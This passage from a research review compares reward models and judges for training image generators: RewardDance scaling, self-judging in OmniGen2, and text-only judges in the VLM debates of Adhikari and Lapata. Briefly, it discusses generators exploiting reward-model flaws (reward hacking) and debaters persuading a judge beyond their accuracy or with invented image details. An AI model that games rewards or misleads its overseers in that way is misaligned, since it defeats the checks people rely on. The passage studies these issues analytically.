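The result was similar for a second unified model, OmniGen2, whose image-reading branch is the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Its average over four tests rose from 79.7 to 83.7 with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B as the judge, and to 84.9 with its own branch as the judge. Most of the difference came from long TIIF-Bench instructions, on which OmniGen2 scored 81.3 with self-judging and 77.9 with the outside judge. The outside judge gave slightly better results on two of the four tests. A judge from an older generation of Qwen with a tenth of the parameters can do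 as well, although both judges use about 3 billion parameters per token.

### RewardDance: larger reward models, better generators

Wu and colleagues reached a different conclusion about size in *RewardDance*. They trained reward models with 1 to 26 billion parameters on preference data and used each to train two image generators, FLUX.1-dev and Seedream-3.0. People then checked whether the images contained the key elements of 240 prompts. The accuracy column shows how often each reward model picked the preferred image in pairs from public datasets that were unlike its training data.

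| Reward model | Accuracy | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream-3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1B | 69.1 | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2B | 69.6 | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4B | 71.9 | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8B | 71.9 | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26B | 80.9 | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Even the smallest reward model improved both generators, so a small judge can be useful. But Seedream-3.0 gained 10.7 points with the largest and only 0.8 with the smallest.

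With the 1B and 2B reward models, the spread of rewards shrank early in training, while with the 26B model it stayed wide until late. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that large reward models resist reward hacking and keep the generator's images varied. The evidence is weak on both points, because rewards can also vary when some images exploit a flaw in the reward model more than others. The spread covers 1,000 training steps with many different prompts, so it doesn't show how varied the images for a single prompt were. The human ratings are more convincing, but they measure only how well the images follow the prompt.

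### Why the two studies disagree about size

The results from *RewardDance* and SpectraReward conflict less than they seem to, because *RewardDance* tests reward models only up to 26 billion parameters, while the clear drop with SpectraReward came at 235 billion. Some conflict remains, since larger judges helped much more consistently in *RewardDance*, even though its reward models are built on InternVL, a family in which size brought no clear benefit with SpectraReward.

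The form of the reward is one possible reason. *RewardDance* uses the probability that one image is better than another, and larger models may improve more at comparing images than at predicting captions. But *PromptEcho* uses almost the same reward as SpectraReward and found that a larger judge helped. In comparisons with the original generator, the one trained with a 32B judge had a win rate 26.8 percentage points above its loss rate, while the gap was 18.3 points for the one trained with an 8B judge. The generator trained with the larger judge also scored higher on three of four public benchmarks, including GenEval (0.82 against 0.77). However, the 32B model had written the training prompts, as captions of real images, so it may have been unusually good at scoring images against them.

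The form of the reward also made little difference in *RewardDance*. With 8B reward models, replacing a score head with the probability of "yes" added 0.8 points for FLUX.1-dev and 0.3 for Seedream-3.0. Adding a reference image for comparison added another 1.4 and 0.6 points. By contrast, going from the 1B to the 26B reward model added 2.9 and 9.9 points.

Training data are a more likely explanation. The reward models in *RewardDance* learned from preference labels, and larger models may learn more from the same labels. The largest model was almost 12 points more accurate on unfamiliar pairs than the smallest. SpectraReward uses VLMs without further training, so a larger judge helps only if its original training made it better at what the reward measures.

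The generator matters too. Increasing the reward model from 8B to 26B raised Seedream-3.0's score by 3.2 points, but raised the score of a version about one fifth its size by only 1.8. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a theoretical reason why a judge may suit one generator better than another. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

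(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is that of the scores for outputs the generator is likely to produce, averaged over prompts. If the variance falls to one eighth, this minimum time doubles. A judge that ranks every pair correctly can therefore still be a poor teacher if it gives nearly equal scores to everything a particular generator makes. A less accurate judge that separates those outputs more clearly may teach it faster. Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported this. GRPO's division by the standard deviation partly compensates for low variance, but it also magnifies the judge's noise.

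No experiment has varied form, data and generator separately. A useful experiment would train the same generator with judges of several sizes from one family, using each judge both before and after it is trained on preference data. It would also repeat each run to measure chance variation.

### A judge that cannot see the image

The judge can also be weaker in sight. In *debate*, two models argue for different answers and a judge with less information decides between them. Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, applied this to questions about images. Their debaters were four VLMs with about 7 billion parameters each, and the judge was a text-only Qwen model with 32 billion. A debate went as follows:

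1. Two VLMs answer the same question. If they disagree, each describes the image and defends the answer it actually gave.
2. They argue for two rounds, and each can see what the other has written.
3. The judge reads the question, both descriptions and the arguments. It checks whether each side's claims are relevant, believable and consistent with that side's own description, then picks an answer.

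For comparison, the judge also questioned a single VLM about its answer, a method called *consultancy*. The table shows percentage accuracy on the questions the VLMs disagreed about.

| VLM | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |

The large gains for the Molmo models are partly due to their opponents, because the judge could side with a better VLM. The result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is more informative because it was the strongest debater. Debate improved on the model's own answers by 5.5 points and consultancy by 4.9, so most of the gain didn't require an opponent and may have come from the larger judge reasoning about the description. Debate did bring the VLMs' persuasiveness closer to their accuracy. Most of them convinced the judge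 more often than they were right in consultancy, but won about as often as they were right in debate.

Adhikari and Lapata also fine-tuned two VLMs on the reasoning behind the blind judge's verdicts, testing each on a dataset left out of its training. The average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 45.3% to 52.1%, and that of LLaVA-OneVision-7B from 63.2% to 67.5%. Fine-tuning on reasoning from consultancy instead gave averages of 43.4% and 65.0%. Some of the gain from the judge's reasoning may come from copying that reasoning or the descriptions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a better VLM than either fine-tuned model.

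A judge that can't see the image has to trust text, and trusting text also misleads many judges that can see it. A VLM that describes an invented object in convincing detail can win the debate if its opponent doesn't challenge the description. If both VLMs misread the image in the same way, they give the same answer and no debate takes place.
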